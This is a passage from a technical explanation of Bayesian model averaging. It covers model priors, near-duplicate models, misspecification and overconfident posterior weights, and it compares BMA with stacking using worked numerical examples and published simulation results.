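The **beta-binomial prior** treats the inclusion probability itself as unknown. In its simplest form, that probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a model with k predictors has a prior probability of

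p(M) = 1 / [(p + 1) × C(p, k)]

where C(p, k) is the number of models of that size. Every size from 0 to p is then equally likely, and models of the same size share its probability equally. With 41 candidates, the probability of seven or fewer predictors is 8/42, or about 1 in 5.

Under this prior, the odds of adding one particular predictor to a model with k of the p candidates are (k + 1)/(p − k). The odds of adding the first predictor are therefore 1 to 41 with 41 candidates and 1 to 1,000 with 1,000 candidates. Each predictor needs stronger evidence when there are more candidates, which guards against predictors that look useful by chance. Under the uniform prior, the odds are 1 to 1 for any number of candidates.

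*Complexity priors* penalise size more heavily. They divide a model's prior probability by p^κ for each predictor it includes, where p is the number of candidate predictors and κ is usually 1 or 2. With the 103 candidates in the Boston housing data and g = √n, adding a predictor must multiply the likelihood by roughly 500 when κ = 1, and by about 50,000 when κ = 2, to keep the model's posterior probability from falling.

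### Eight model priors on fourteen datasets

Porwal and Raftery compared eight model priors, each combined with g = √n, local empirical Bayes and hyper-g, the three parameter priors that had done best in their earlier comparison of methods. They used 14 real datasets with 40 to 21,263 observations and 14 to 3,116 candidate predictors. To score forecasts, they split each dataset at random 100 times, each time fitting the models to three quarters of the data and predicting the rest. Scoring coefficient estimates requires knowing the true coefficients, so for each dataset they simulated 100 sets of outcomes from a regression chosen to resemble it.

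The table gives their results for g = √n, relative to the simplest beta-binomial prior. Lower is better in the three error columns. The overall score also includes point and interval estimates of coefficients and how well the method identifies the right predictors.

| Model prior | Point forecast error | Interval forecast score | Overall score | Predictors used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial, all sizes equally likely | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
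| Beta-binomial, expected size 7 | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.005 | 0.92 |
| Beta-binomial, estimated from the data | 1.004 | 1.001 | 1.012 | 0.96 |
| Fixed inclusion probability, expected size 7 | 1.000 | 1.011 | 1.052 | 0.84 |
| Fixed inclusion probability, estimated from the data | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.085 | 1.07 |
| Uniform over models | 1.179 | 1.070 | 1.200 | 1.34 |
| Complexity, κ = 1 | 1.047 | 1.023 | 1.298 | 0.56 |
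| Complexity, κ = 2 | 1.255 | 1.096 | 1.787 | 0.41 |

The simplest beta-binomial prior had the best overall score with each of the three parameter priors. But the first five rows are within about 1 per cent of each other for forecasting, so the choice among them hardly matters there. The uniform prior used 34 per cent more predictors than the reference and had an 18 per cent larger point forecast error. With local empirical Bayes, its error was 28 per cent larger than that of the beta-binomial prior.

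A forecaster should look at the forecast columns as well as the overall ranking. The complexity prior with κ = 1 ranks below the uniform prior overall, mainly because its intervals for coefficients scored about twice as badly as the reference, but its forecasts were clearly better than the uniform prior's. Dropping a predictor with a small effect can make the interval for its coefficient much worse while barely changing the forecast.

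In theory, complexity priors have the advantage of rejecting useless predictors quickly as data accumulate. But in simulations with realistic sample sizes, Rossell (2018), in *Concentration of posterior probabilities and normalized L0 criteria*, found that a beta-binomial prior better balanced finding real effects with excluding false ones.

Eicher and colleagues found more support for the uniform model prior when they compared 12 parameter priors with two model priors, uniform and expected size 7, on the growth data and two simulated examples. The unit information prior (g = n) with a uniform model prior generally predicted best. The results may disagree partly because the two kinds of prior can offset each other. In the growth data, with 72 countries, using g = n instead of g = √n has about the same effect as cutting the prior odds of each predictor to a third. A strict parameter prior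 can therefore compensate for a lenient model prior, and Porwal and Raftery did not include g = n in their comparison.

In some applications the choice of priors makes no visible difference. For their projections of reading and mathematics proficiency, Kaplan and colleagues combined four parameter priors with uniform, binomial and beta-binomial model priors. Predictive performance, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, was virtually the same for every combination. Repeating such a check takes little effort, and a forecaster learns more from it about the problem at hand than from an average over other people's datasets.

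### Near-copies of a model

Equal prior probabilities also distort the forecast when some candidates are almost the same model. Suppose the forecaster with models A, B and C adds a near-copy of C with the same marginal likelihood and the same forecast, and gives all four models equal prior probabilities. A's weight falls to 0.55 and B's to 0.27, while the two versions of C together have 0.18. The point forecast rises from 2.7 to 3.0, although the copy adds no information. Splitting C's original prior probability between the two versions would restore the forecast of 2.7.

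Yao and colleagues tested this effect by simulation. They drew data from N(3.4, 1), a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and averaged eight candidates, N(1, 1) to N(8, 1). They then added more and more copies of N(4, 1), keeping the sample size at 15. In a sample whose mean is exactly 3.4, N(3, 1) is about 4.5 times as probable as a single N(4, 1), so five copies together outweigh it. As the copies accumulated, BMA put more weight on N(4, 1), and the average log score of BMA's predictions on new data got worse. Stacking, which chooses the weights that best predict held-out data, was unaffected apart from numerical noise, because a copy adds no new distribution to combine.

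The same problem arises in regression with highly correlated predictors. *Dilution Priors* (George, 2010) considers one distinctive predictor, X₁, and a group of others that are nearly identical. Including any of the group has the same effect as including all of it, so there are effectively only four models: neither, X₁ alone, the group alone, or both. A sensible prior would give each a probability of ¼. With ten predictors, the uniform prior gives X₁ alone a probability of 1/1,024 and gives almost one half to X₁ with at least one of the others. If only X₁ matters, the prior favors including both X₁ and the group over the right model by 511 to 1.

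George's remedy is a *dilution prior*, which spreads probability evenly over neighbourhoods of similar models and then divides each neighbourhood's share among its members. He suggests three ways to build one:

- **Random data.** The analyst fixes the number of predictors, generates pure noise as the outcome, and finds the regression of that size that fits it best. A model's prior probability is the share of repetitions in which it wins. Near-copies split their wins, but the analyst has to consider every model, which is expensive.
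- **Correlation.** The analyst multiplies a model's prior probability by the determinant of its predictors' correlation matrix. For two predictors with a correlation of 0.95, this factor is about 0.10. It is cheap to compute, but it only penalises similar predictors that appear together. Two one-predictor models that use near-copies both keep their full probability.
- **Distance between models.** The analyst makes each model's prior probability proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models have a probability of ⅓ each. If two of them become identical, the third has ½ and the twins have ¼ each. This works for any kind of model, including the normal distributions in the simulation by Yao and colleagues.

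A beta-binomial prior does not solve the problem of near-copies, because it still treats every predictor as a separate candidate. George advises against dilution when comparing the evidence for two models, since the result should not depend on whether a third model is on the list. Porwal and Raftery left dilution priors out of their comparison, noting that these priors need more computing, had worked only with relatively few predictors, and were not available in public software in 2022. For a short list of models, a forecaster can get much of the benefit by grouping obvious near-copies by hand and giving each group one share of the prior.

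### A true model with the wrong prior

Yao and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the candidate set contained the true model. They generated outcomes from 15 independent predictors, all with real effects, and compared 15 nested regressions. The first regression used only the first predictor, the second used the first two, and so on up to the true model, which used all 15. They gave every coefficient in every regression the same wide normal prior, N(0, 10). They repeated the experiment 100 times for samples of 5 to 200 observations and scored each method on 200 new outcomes.

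In the larger samples, stacking and most of the other methods put nearly all their weight on the full model. BMA did not, and it predicted clearly worse. Choosing the single model with the highest marginal likelihood failed in the same way.

Yao and colleagues blame the parameter priors. The formula they used to generate the data gives true coefficients between about 0.11 and 0.76, far smaller than most draws from the prior. The prior's excess width penalizes a model once for each coefficient, so the full model, which is the true one, receives the largest penalty. Each tenfold widening of the prior divides the full model's odds relative to the ten-predictor model by about 100,000.

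BMA's guarantee holds only on average over the prior, and an N(0, 10) prior assigns extremely low probability to a case with 15 small effects.

With enough data, BMA would still give almost all the weight to the full model, because the evidence for a real effect grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the penalty for each coefficient grows only with the logarithm of that number. But the weakest effects here are so small that 200 observations provide little evidence about them, and many forecasters, such as an economist with thirty years of growth figures, have far fewer.

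## What happens when no candidate model is true

More data eventually outweigh a badly chosen prior, but they cannot add a missing model to the candidate set. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, similarly notes that in parameter inference the prior's influence fades as the sample grows, while the effect of a misspecified model generally does not. When every candidate is wrong, the BMA weights still add up to one, and with enough data a single wrong model normally gets nearly all the weight.

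### Which wrong model gets the weight

Take two models without free parameters, with densities p_1 and p_2, and independent observations y_1 to y_n. By Bayes' theorem,

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ_i log [p_1(y_i) / p_2(y_i)]

Dividing the sum by n gives an average, which approaches its expected value as observations accumulate. If g is the true density, that expected value is

E[log p_1(y)] − E[log p_2(y)] = KL(g, p_2) − KL(g, p_1)

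where KL(g, p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from g. The log odds therefore grow roughly in proportion to n, in favour of the model with the smaller divergence, while the prior odds stay fixed. Any difference in divergence is decisive in the end, however small it is.

If the models have parameters, each model's divergence from the true distribution at its best-fitting parameter values determines which model gets the weight. The penalty of about ½ log n per parameter grows too slowly to change the result. Hong and Preston (2008), in *Bayesian Averaging, Prediction and Nonnested Model Selection*, prove under weak conditions that a model with a strictly smaller divergence than the others ends up with all the weight, whether or not it is true.

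The simulation by Yao and colleagues can be worked out by hand. The data come from N(3.4, 1), and the candidates, N(1, 1) to N(8, 1), have equal prior probabilities. The divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means. It is 0.08 for N(3, 1), 0.18 for N(4, 1) and at least 0.98 for the others, so all candidates except N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) soon lose nearly all their posterior weight.

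An observation y changes the log odds of N(3, 1) over N(4, 1) by

½(y − 4)² − ½(y − 3)² = 3.5 − y

Each observation changes the log odds by 0.1 on average, the difference between the two divergences, with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 observations the log odds average 10, with a standard deviation of 10, and they still favour N(4, 1) in about 16 per cent of samples. After 1,000 observations they average 100, with a standard deviation of 32, and favour N(4, 1) in fewer than one sample in a thousand.

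One bad observation can cancel much of this evidence. If someone types 13.4 instead of 3.4, the log odds change by −9.9, which offsets almost all of the contribution from 100 typical observations. Jewson attributes this weakness to the log score, which falls without limit as the density at the observed value approaches zero.

The closest candidate in Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't always have the best point forecast either. Suppose the candidates were N(3, 1) and a normal distribution with the correct mean of 3.4 but a standard deviation of 0.5. The second has a divergence of 0.81, because it gives very low density to outcomes far from 3.4. BMA would soon put nearly all its weight on N(3, 1), which has the worse point forecast but the smaller divergence.

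### How much the wrong model costs

Once N(3, 1) has all the weight, the point forecast is 3, and its expected squared error is 1 + 0.4² = 1.16, compared with 1.00 for a forecaster who knew the true mean. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.04 to 4.96 and contains about 93 per cent of outcomes, with 5.9 per cent above it and 0.9 per cent below. Stacking keeps both N(3, 1) and N(4, 1), so its point forecast stays close to the true mean of 3.4.

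The loss is modest because the nearest candidate is only 0.4 standard deviations from the truth. If the only candidates were N(1, 1) and N(5, 1), the weight would go to N(5, 1), the expected squared error would be 3.56, and the interval would contain 64 per cent of outcomes. The original gap of 0.4 would also do more harm if the data were more precise. If the truth and all eight candidates had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the expected squared error would be 0.17, compared with 0.01 under the true model, and the interval would contain 2 per cent of outcomes.

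The added error from having no true candidate can be negligible if the candidates are close enough together. With candidates 0.1 apart, one would always be within 0.05 of the true mean, and the expected squared error would be at most 1.0025. In *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013) describe a problem as effectively M-closed when the candidates include such a good approximation.

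In a variant of their 15-predictor simulation, Yao and colleagues gave each candidate regression only one predictor. BMA predicted better than choosing a single regression, but its advantage disappeared as the sample grew because BMA also ended up using one regression. Diebold had warned about this large-sample problem in 1991.

### Near-certainty by chance

If the true mean is 3.5 instead of 3.4, N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) are equally wrong, but with enough data one of them usually gets nearly all the weight. Each observation still changes the log odds by 3.5 − y, and the average change is now zero. The changes add up like the steps of a random walk, so the log odds have a standard deviation of √n, which is 10 after 100 observations and 100 after 10,000. Log odds of only 4.6 in either direction give one model a weight of 99 per cent.

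The table gives the share of samples in which a model's weight exceeds 99 per cent.

| Observations | N(3, 1), true mean 3.4 | N(4, 1), true mean 3.4 | Either model, true mean 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 7% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0% | 96% |

If the true mean were 3.5, two forecasters with separate samples of 10,000 observations would favor different models about half the time, and each would usually be almost certain of their model. Both would have an expected squared error of 1.25, while weighting the models equally would reduce it to 1.00.

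Yang and Zhu (2018) studied this behaviour in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* because of a puzzle in biology. Biologists use Bayesian methods to work out evolutionary trees, which show how species descend from common ancestors. These methods often give one tree a probability close to 1. The first such analysis gave a tree of five ape species a probability of 0.9999, using only 739 positions in their DNA. But different assumptions about how DNA changes can give conflicting trees, each with very high probability.

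Yang and Zhu's simplest example is a fair coin and two equally wrong models, one with a 0.4 probability of heads and the other with 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, one of the models has a posterior probability of at least 99 per cent in 73 per cent of data sets. After a million tosses, this happens in 99.1 per cent of them. If the first model puts the probability of heads at 0.42 instead, it is closer to the truth and eventually receives nearly all the posterior probability, but Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". After 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has a posterior probability above 99 per cent in 14.8 per cent of data sets, and this kind of error happens more than 1 per cent of the time at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

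The problem arises when the models err in opposite directions. If the two models predict probabilities of 0.4 and 0.42, the posterior weight settles on the better one without this problem, because data that fit 0.42 poorly usually fit 0.4 even worse.

Comparing evolutionary trees gives results much like those in the coin example. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA in which some positions change faster than others, then analysed it as if all positions changed at the same rate. With 10,000 positions and a true tree that was hard to tell from its rivals, the analysis rejected the true tree at the 1 per cent level in 25.0 per cent of data sets and accepted a wrong tree at that level in 16.6 per cent.

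Random weights do little harm to a forecast if the models make similar predictions. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, the data come from N(0, 1), and one model restricts the mean to be negative while the other restricts it to be positive. Even in very large samples, the first model's probability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. But both models estimate a mean very close to zero, so the weights hardly affect the forecast. The weights matter more with N(3, 1) and N(4, 1), because those models' forecasts differ by one unit.

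*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) notes that in practice the weights often concentrate entirely on one model, and that theoretical work on the problem is scarce. A reader commenting on a 2024 blog post with the same title suggests Huggins and Miller's *bagged posteriors* as a remedy. The analyst draws many new samples from the observed data with replacement, computes the weights for each, and averages them. Suppose the candidates are N(3, 1) and N(4, 1), and 100 observations have an average of 3.45 and a variance of 1. BMA gives N(3, 1) a weight of 0.993, while bagging gives it about 0.69, because many of the new samples have averages above 3.5 and so favor N(4, 1). Bagging only slows the concentration, because if one model is closer to the truth, it still gets all the weight with enough data.

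### When the weights stay spread out

In practice, an average of several forecasts often beats each of them. Hong and Preston point out that BMA can achieve this in large samples only if at least two models keep substantial weight. They suggest that this happens when the models are all wrong but close to each other.

Suppose the candidates were N(3.3, 1) and N(3.6, 1), with a true mean of 3.4. After 100 observations the log odds would average 1.5 in favour of the first, with a standard deviation of 3, so both models would often keep substantial weight. But averaging could improve the point prediction only slightly, because the two models have expected squared errors of 1.01 and 1.04, and no combination can go below 1.00.

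The log odds between two models vary from sample to sample in proportion to √n, so in a large sample they stay near zero only if a single observation hardly changes them. That requires the models to give almost the same density to nearly every outcome that occurs, which makes their forecasts almost the same too. Averaging such similar models can explain small gains from BMA in large samples, but large gains are more likely when there are too few data to separate models that disagree.

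For nested models, Hong and Preston find that the weight stays spread across models only in a narrow range of cases. With 100 observations, the BIC penalty for an extra predictor is about 2.3 on the log scale. If the predictor improves the log likelihood by about that much, the models with and without it both keep substantial weight. If the predictor is much stronger, the larger model gets nearly all the weight, and if it is useless, the smaller model gets nearly all of it as the sample grows.

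### A missing model leaves no trace in the weights

Suppose the forecaster in the running example had never thought of model C. The point forecast would fall to 2.33, and the equal-tailed 95 per cent interval would shrink by half, from [1.13, 6.34] to [1.11, 3.72]. Under the average of all three models, this shorter interval has only an 86 per cent probability of containing the outcome. If C were true, it would almost never contain it.

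The calculation does not reveal the gap. The log marginal likelihoods of A and B are still −100.0 and −100.7, and A is still twice as probable as B. These weights would be the same even if some unknown model had a log marginal likelihood of −60, because dividing by the candidates' total removes information about how well they did as a group. The shorter interval even looks like an improvement because it seems more precise.

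A *predictive check* compares the observed data with data simulated from a model, without reference to other models. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a data set of the same size, and computes a summary such as the average or the largest value. After repeating this many times, the analyst counts how often the simulated summary is at least as extreme as the observed one.

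With 100 observations that average 3.4, BMA gives N(3, 1) a weight of 0.99995. But averages of 100 draws from N(3, 1) have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the observed average is four standard deviations too high. If N(3, 1) were true, a deviation that large in either direction would occur about once in 16,000 samples. The observed average is six standard deviations too low for N(4, 1). The weights therefore rank the two models correctly, even though neither is adequate. Hong and Preston also warn that specification tests may reject even the model that wins a comparison.

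A model with a free mean will usually reproduce the observed average even if it is wrong in other ways, so the analyst should check features that the model has no free parameter to match, such as the spread or the most extreme values. The checks should also reflect the purpose of the forecast. For example, if a hospital needs to plan for unusually busy days, the analyst should check the highest counts.

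Past data may not reveal that a model is missing. In the running example, A, B and C all predicted the past data about equally well, so a check of A and B could easily find nothing wrong. Under A and B alone, a new outcome of 4.5 or more has a probability of about 1 in 2,200, and one of 6 or more has a probability of about 1 in 3 billion. If C were true, the first new observation would almost certainly expose the problem, but the first forecast would already have failed.

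### A good log score with poor point forecasts

BMA can also need many observations before it puts most of its weight on the closest candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found an example in ordinary regression in which the candidates had the right equation for the mean and only their assumption about the noise was wrong.

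The outcome depended on the first four of 50 possible predictors, each with a coefficient of 0.1. Each data point had a 50% chance of being "easy", with every predictor and the outcome exactly zero. Otherwise, its predictors were drawn independently from N(0, 1) and its noise was normal with variance 1/20. The candidates were nested regressions on the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 50 predictors, each with a single noise variance for all points. The best candidate used the four real predictors and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two kinds of point.

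The easy points lie exactly on the correct regression line, but over 30 runs BMA moved its weight to regressions with far too many predictors. Its squared error was much higher than that of the best candidate, and it was overconfident, since its squared errors were larger than it predicted. In a comparison experiment where the noise variance was 1/40 at every point, BMA did very well. Raising the number of possible predictors from 50 to 100 made no difference in that comparison, but it made the results with easy points worse. With easy points, BMA recovered only at very large sample sizes, and it needed more data with 100 predictors than with 50.

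The log score is the cause. At an easy point every predictor is zero, so the coefficients have no effect on the forecast. A regression with many predictors fits the noisy points too closely, which lowers its estimate of the noise. Halving the estimated standard deviation doubles the density at an outcome exactly on the line, which adds 0.69 to the log score at each easy point. At the other points, uncertainty about the many coefficients widens the forecast, which limits the loss in log score there. The combined forecast is therefore narrow at the easy points and wide elsewhere. It resembles the true process more closely than any single candidate can, even though its mean is poor.

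Grünwald and van Ommen use *hypercompression* to mean that BMA has a better total log score than the best single set of parameter values. In one run, BMA was ahead of the best coefficients and noise variance until about the hundredth observation. If the parameter values had been drawn from the prior and the data generated from them, the probability of BMA leading those values by K or more would be at most e^−K. After about 90 observations the lead was more than 30, which would have a probability below 1 in 10 trillion. With real data, nobody knows the best parameter values, but a forecaster can still compare the squared errors of new forecasts with the variances that BMA predicted.

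As a remedy, they raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, the *learning rate*, so that each observation counts for less. Their SafeBayes method chooses η by forecasting each observation from the earlier ones. It scores the parameter values separately because scoring their mixture would reward hypercompression. SafeBayes did far better than standard BMA when the data included the easy points, and only slightly worse when they didn't. In a longer report under the same title, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found that BIC and cross-validation also had serious problems with these data.

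In the N(3.4, 1) example, a lower learning rate would slow the growth of the weight on N(3, 1), but the weight would still approach 1 as data accumulated. With η = 0.4, the log odds after 100 observations would be about 4 instead of 10, and the weight would be 0.98 instead of 0.99995.

Few real data sets have half their points exactly on the regression line, and Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to cause problems. The effect was smaller but persisted when they moved the easy points and added some noise to them. They also cite work by De Heide in which SafeBayes clearly beat standard Bayesian methods on several real data sets. The experiment is a good reason to check squared errors directly when the goal is a point forecast, especially if the noise may vary between observations.

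### What still holds for any data

For a single outcome, the log score of the BMA mixture is never more than log(1/w_k) below model k's, whatever the true process. A similar limit, with prior probabilities in place of posterior ones, holds for the total *log loss* over the whole data set. Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The limit follows because the probability that BMA gives to the whole data set is at least as large as any one term in the sum:

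p(D) = Σ_k p(M_k) p(D | M_k) ≥ p(M_j) p(D | M_j)

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

−log p(D) ≤ −log p(D | M_j) + log(1/p(M_j))

When BMA forecasts each observation from the earlier ones, its total log loss exceeds that of any candidate M_j, including the best one, by at most log(1/p(M_j)), where p(M_j) is the candidate's prior probability. With eight equally probable candidates, this limit is log 8, or 2.08, which is about 0.02 per forecast over 100 forecasts. Even with the 2.2 trillion regressions for the growth data and a uniform prior, the limit is only 28.4.

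The argument uses only arithmetic, so it holds for dependent data, outliers and processes that nobody could specify. A forecaster who suspects that one candidate may be far better than the rest can include it with only a small, known loss in performance.

But the guarantee promises no gain over the best candidate. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so p(D) is never higher than the best candidate's marginal likelihood. BMA's total log loss therefore always lies between that of the best candidate and 2.08 above it. (The hypercompression in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment doesn't contradict this, because there BMA beat one fixed set of parameter values, not the best of the 51 regressions.)

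After 1,000 observations from N(3.4, 1), the total log loss of N(3, 1) is on average 80 higher than that of the true distribution. BMA's total is about 82 higher. A fixed blend of 60 per cent N(3, 1) and 40 per cent N(4, 1) would be only about 11 higher, but the guarantee doesn't cover blends. It also doesn't cover squared error, so BMA could satisfy it in the regression experiment and still give poor point forecasts.

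### What a prior over false models means

Steel describes the main objection to BMA in this setting as a perceived logical tension between knowing that the true model is missing and assigning probabilities to the candidates. A forecaster who reads these as the probabilities that each candidate is true should set them all to zero.

Clarke and colleagues think the difficulty depends on the problem. In one example, they treat the collected works of Shakespeare as a sequence of letters, and a forecaster has to predict the next one. The forecaster could do better than guessing, but it makes no sense to write down a true model of how Shakespeare produced the letters, let alone a prior for it. Clarke and colleagues believe most scientific problems are less extreme, since most researchers think a true model exists even if they can only approximate it. Even then, they say, it may not be possible to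 assign a meaningful prior in the usual way.

Steel treats the prior as a belief about which models are useful proxies for the real process, and George argues that an average can come closer to the truth than any of its members. This holds in the N(3.4, 1) example, where the 60–40 blend is much closer to the truth than either model. But BMA reaches such a blend only by chance and moves away from it as data accumulate.

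Steel's reading makes sense for the prior weights, but it doesn't carry over to the posterior weights. In the example with 100 observations that average 3.45, suppose the forecaster knows that the data are normal with variance 1 but has no strong prior belief about the mean. N(3, 1) is the best proxy among the eight candidates if the true mean is between 2.5 and 3.5. Given the data, the probability of this is about 0.69, close to the weight from bagging. BMA gives N(3, 1) a weight of 0.993 because it computes the probability that N(3, 1) is exactly true, assuming that one of the eight candidates is.

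Jewson reviews a justification by Bissiri and colleagues (2016) that does not require a true model. It defines the posterior as the best compromise between a low log loss on the data and closeness to the prior. Applied to a list of models, it chooses the weights q_k that minimise

Σ_k q_k [−log p(D | M_k)] + Σ_k q_k log [q_k / p(M_k)]

The solution is exactly the posterior model probabilities, so a forecaster who accepts this criterion can use BMA without believing in any of the models. But the first term averages the models' separate losses and leaves out the loss of their combined forecast. If N(3, 1) has a lower loss than N(4, 1), shifting weight to N(3, 1) always lowers this term, even when a blend forecasts better than either. The second term favours spreading the weight, but with eight equally probable candidates it cannot exceed 2.08, while the difference in losses grows with every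 observation.

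## Choosing weights by predictive performance

BMA can move nearly all its weight to one model even when a blend would forecast better, because Bayes' theorem scores each model separately. *Stacking* instead chooses the weights that give the best combined predictions of held-out data. David Wolpert proposed the idea in 1992 for point forecasts, and Yao and colleagues extended it to predictive distributions. It takes four steps:

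1. Leave out one observation, fit every model to the rest, and record each model's prediction of the missing observation.
2. Do the same for every other observation.
3. Find the weights that make the combined predictions most accurate. No weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to one.
4. Refit every model to all the data and combine the new forecasts with those weights.

Without the first step, models with many parameters would get too much weight, because they fit their training data most closely.

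*Stacking of means* measures accuracy by squared error. If m_{k,−i} is model k's mean forecast of observation y_i from the other observations, the weights minimise

Σ_i (y_i − Σ_k w_k m_{k,−i})²

*Stacking of distributions* uses the log score, so the weights maximise

Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p(y_i | y_{−i}, M_k)

where y_{−i} is the data without y_i.

Take the coin that landed heads seven times in ten. The model of unknown bias gives each left-out head a probability of 7/11 and each left-out tail 3/11, while the fair-coin model gives ½ to both. If w is the weight on the model of unknown bias, the total log score is

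7 log(½ + 3w/22) + 3 log(½ − 5w/22)

which is highest at w = 0.44. BMA also gives this model 0.44, but the match is a coincidence, as other results show.

| Heads in ten tosses | Stacking weight on unknown bias | BMA weight on unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

One more head changes the stacking weight by about 0.4, so ten tosses are too few to settle it.

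In the running example, the marginal likelihoods of A, B and C determine the BMA weights but not the stacking weights, which depend on where each model predicts well. If B's density were slightly lower than A's at every left-out observation, stacking would give B no weight. B could have the same total score and get nearly as much weight as A if it predicted half the observations much better than A and the rest much worse.

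### Blending N(3, 1) and N(4, 1)

In one example, the data come from N(3.4, 1) and the candidate models are N(1, 1) to N(8, 1). These models have no parameters to estimate, so leaving out an observation doesn't change their predictions, and stacking of means only has to match the sample average. In a very large sample that average is 3.4, and weights of 0.6 on N(3, 1) and 0.4 on N(4, 1) match it. The expected squared error is then 1.00, the lowest possible, compared with 1.16 for BMA, which ends up forecasting 3.

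The spread of the blend is not quite right. Its variance is the variance within each model plus the variance between their means:

1 + 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 1.24

The true variance is 1, so the blend's intervals are slightly too wide. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.25 to 5.59 and contains 97 per cent of outcomes, while BMA's interval contains 93 per cent.

Many other weights also give a mean of 3.4. Putting 0.52 on N(1, 1) and 0.48 on N(6, 1), for example, gives an equally good point forecast, but the variance is 7.24 and the density at 3.4 is about a twentieth of its true value. Squared error can't distinguish this blend from the first one, so stacking of means alone doesn't determine a predictive distribution. Stacking of distributions does distinguish them, and in a very large sample it puts about 0.62 on N(3, 1), 0.38 on N(4, 1) and nothing on the rest.

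With n observations, stacking of means forecasts the sample average, which has an expected squared error of about 1 + 1/n. With seven or more observations, this is lower than the 1.16 from always forecasting 3. Across 500 simulated samples, Yao and colleagues found that stacking of distributions had the best log score except when the sample was extremely small. Its squared error was almost the same as that of stacking of means, and both were lower than BMA's.

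No weighted average of these densities can equal N(3.4, 1), because differences between their means always add variance. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, suggests averaging the logarithms of the distributions' Fourier transforms and then transforming back, but does not test this method. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it would give exactly N(3.4, 1), as would averaging quantiles.

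### Models as ingredients of a forecast

BMA treats the candidates as rival hypotheses, one of which is true. Clyde and Iversen (2013), in *Bayesian model averaging in the M-open framework*, treat the weights as a decision, so the models become ingredients of a forecast. Under squared error, the forecaster wants the weights that minimise

∫ (y_new − Σ_k w_k m_k)² p(y_new | D, M_true) dy_new

where m_k is model k's forecast and M_true is the true process, which lies outside the candidate set. Nobody can compute this integral without knowing M_true. But the observed data came from the true process, so the average loss on left-out observations can serve as an estimate, and minimising that average is stacking.

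Le and Clarke (2017) formally prove this argument in *A Bayes Interpretation of Stacking for M-Complete and M-Open Settings*. They show that, for squared error, absolute error and log loss, the average loss on left-out observations approaches the posterior expected loss as data accumulate. They assume that outcomes are independent and predictors are bounded. For squared error, the outcomes must also have finite moments slightly beyond the fourth, which rules out very heavy tails.

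The expected loss in the theorems is an average over a weighted mixture of the candidate models, which stands in for a data-generating process that nobody can write down. Le and Clarke therefore claim the result only for M-complete problems. They define M-open problems as those where no true model can be conceived, so the convergence in their theorem has no meaning for them. A forecaster can still use stacking for M-open problems, but has to assume that future data will resemble the past.

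Le and Clarke also object to making the weights sum to one. Suppose an outcome depends equally on two uncorrelated predictors, and each of two regressions uses only one of them. Under this constraint, stacking gives each regression a weight of ½, so the combined forecast responds to each predictor half as strongly as it should. The correct weights are 1 and 1. Dropping the constraint suits point forecasts, though the weights are then harder to estimate from few data. For predictive distributions, the weights must still sum to one so that the total probability is one.

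### Stacking and BMA in simulations

Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, tested how the comparison between the two methods depends on where the true model lies relative to the candidates. The three candidate regressions used predictors 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, respectively. Clarke simulated samples of 100 observations from each of four true models, with uncorrelated predictors, true coefficients of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The table gives the estimated risk, based on the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients, so lower values are better.

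| Predictors in the true model | BMA | Stacking | Most probable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1, 2, 4, 10 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1, 2, 10, 11 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

BMA did best in the first row, where the true model was a candidate. Stacking did best in the middle two rows, where the closest candidate lacked predictors that other candidates contained. In the last row, no candidate contained predictors 10 and 11, so blending could not bring them in, and their effects behaved like extra noise.

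Across a wider set of examples, Clarke found that BMA was never worse than stacking when the true model was a candidate and the noise was about as large as the coefficients and predictors. When the candidates could not approximate the truth well, stacking usually won, sometimes by a wide margin. The direction of the error mattered as well as its size. When the candidates were built from every subset of the predictors, BMA did better if they could closely approximate the missing term; otherwise, stacking tended to do better. Clarke admits that it is hard to tell in advance which case applies.

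The experiment by Yao and colleagues with 15 single-predictor regressions favours blending more strongly. The 15 predictors together explained 80 per cent of the variance. With samples of 5 to 200 observations, Yao and colleagues compared seven methods:

- stacking of distributions and stacking of means
- BMA and two versions of pseudo-BMA, which weights models by their scores on left-out data
- choosing one model by marginal likelihood or by its score on left-out data

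Stacking had the best log score on new data even in small samples, and stacking of distributions was the best method in large samples. BMA performed about as well as the simpler version of pseudo-BMA.

Stacking works well in this example because each candidate model captures different information about the outcome. However, a forecaster could simply fit one regression with all 15 predictors. Stacking is more useful when the models are hard to merge, for example when they come from different research groups or use different equations.

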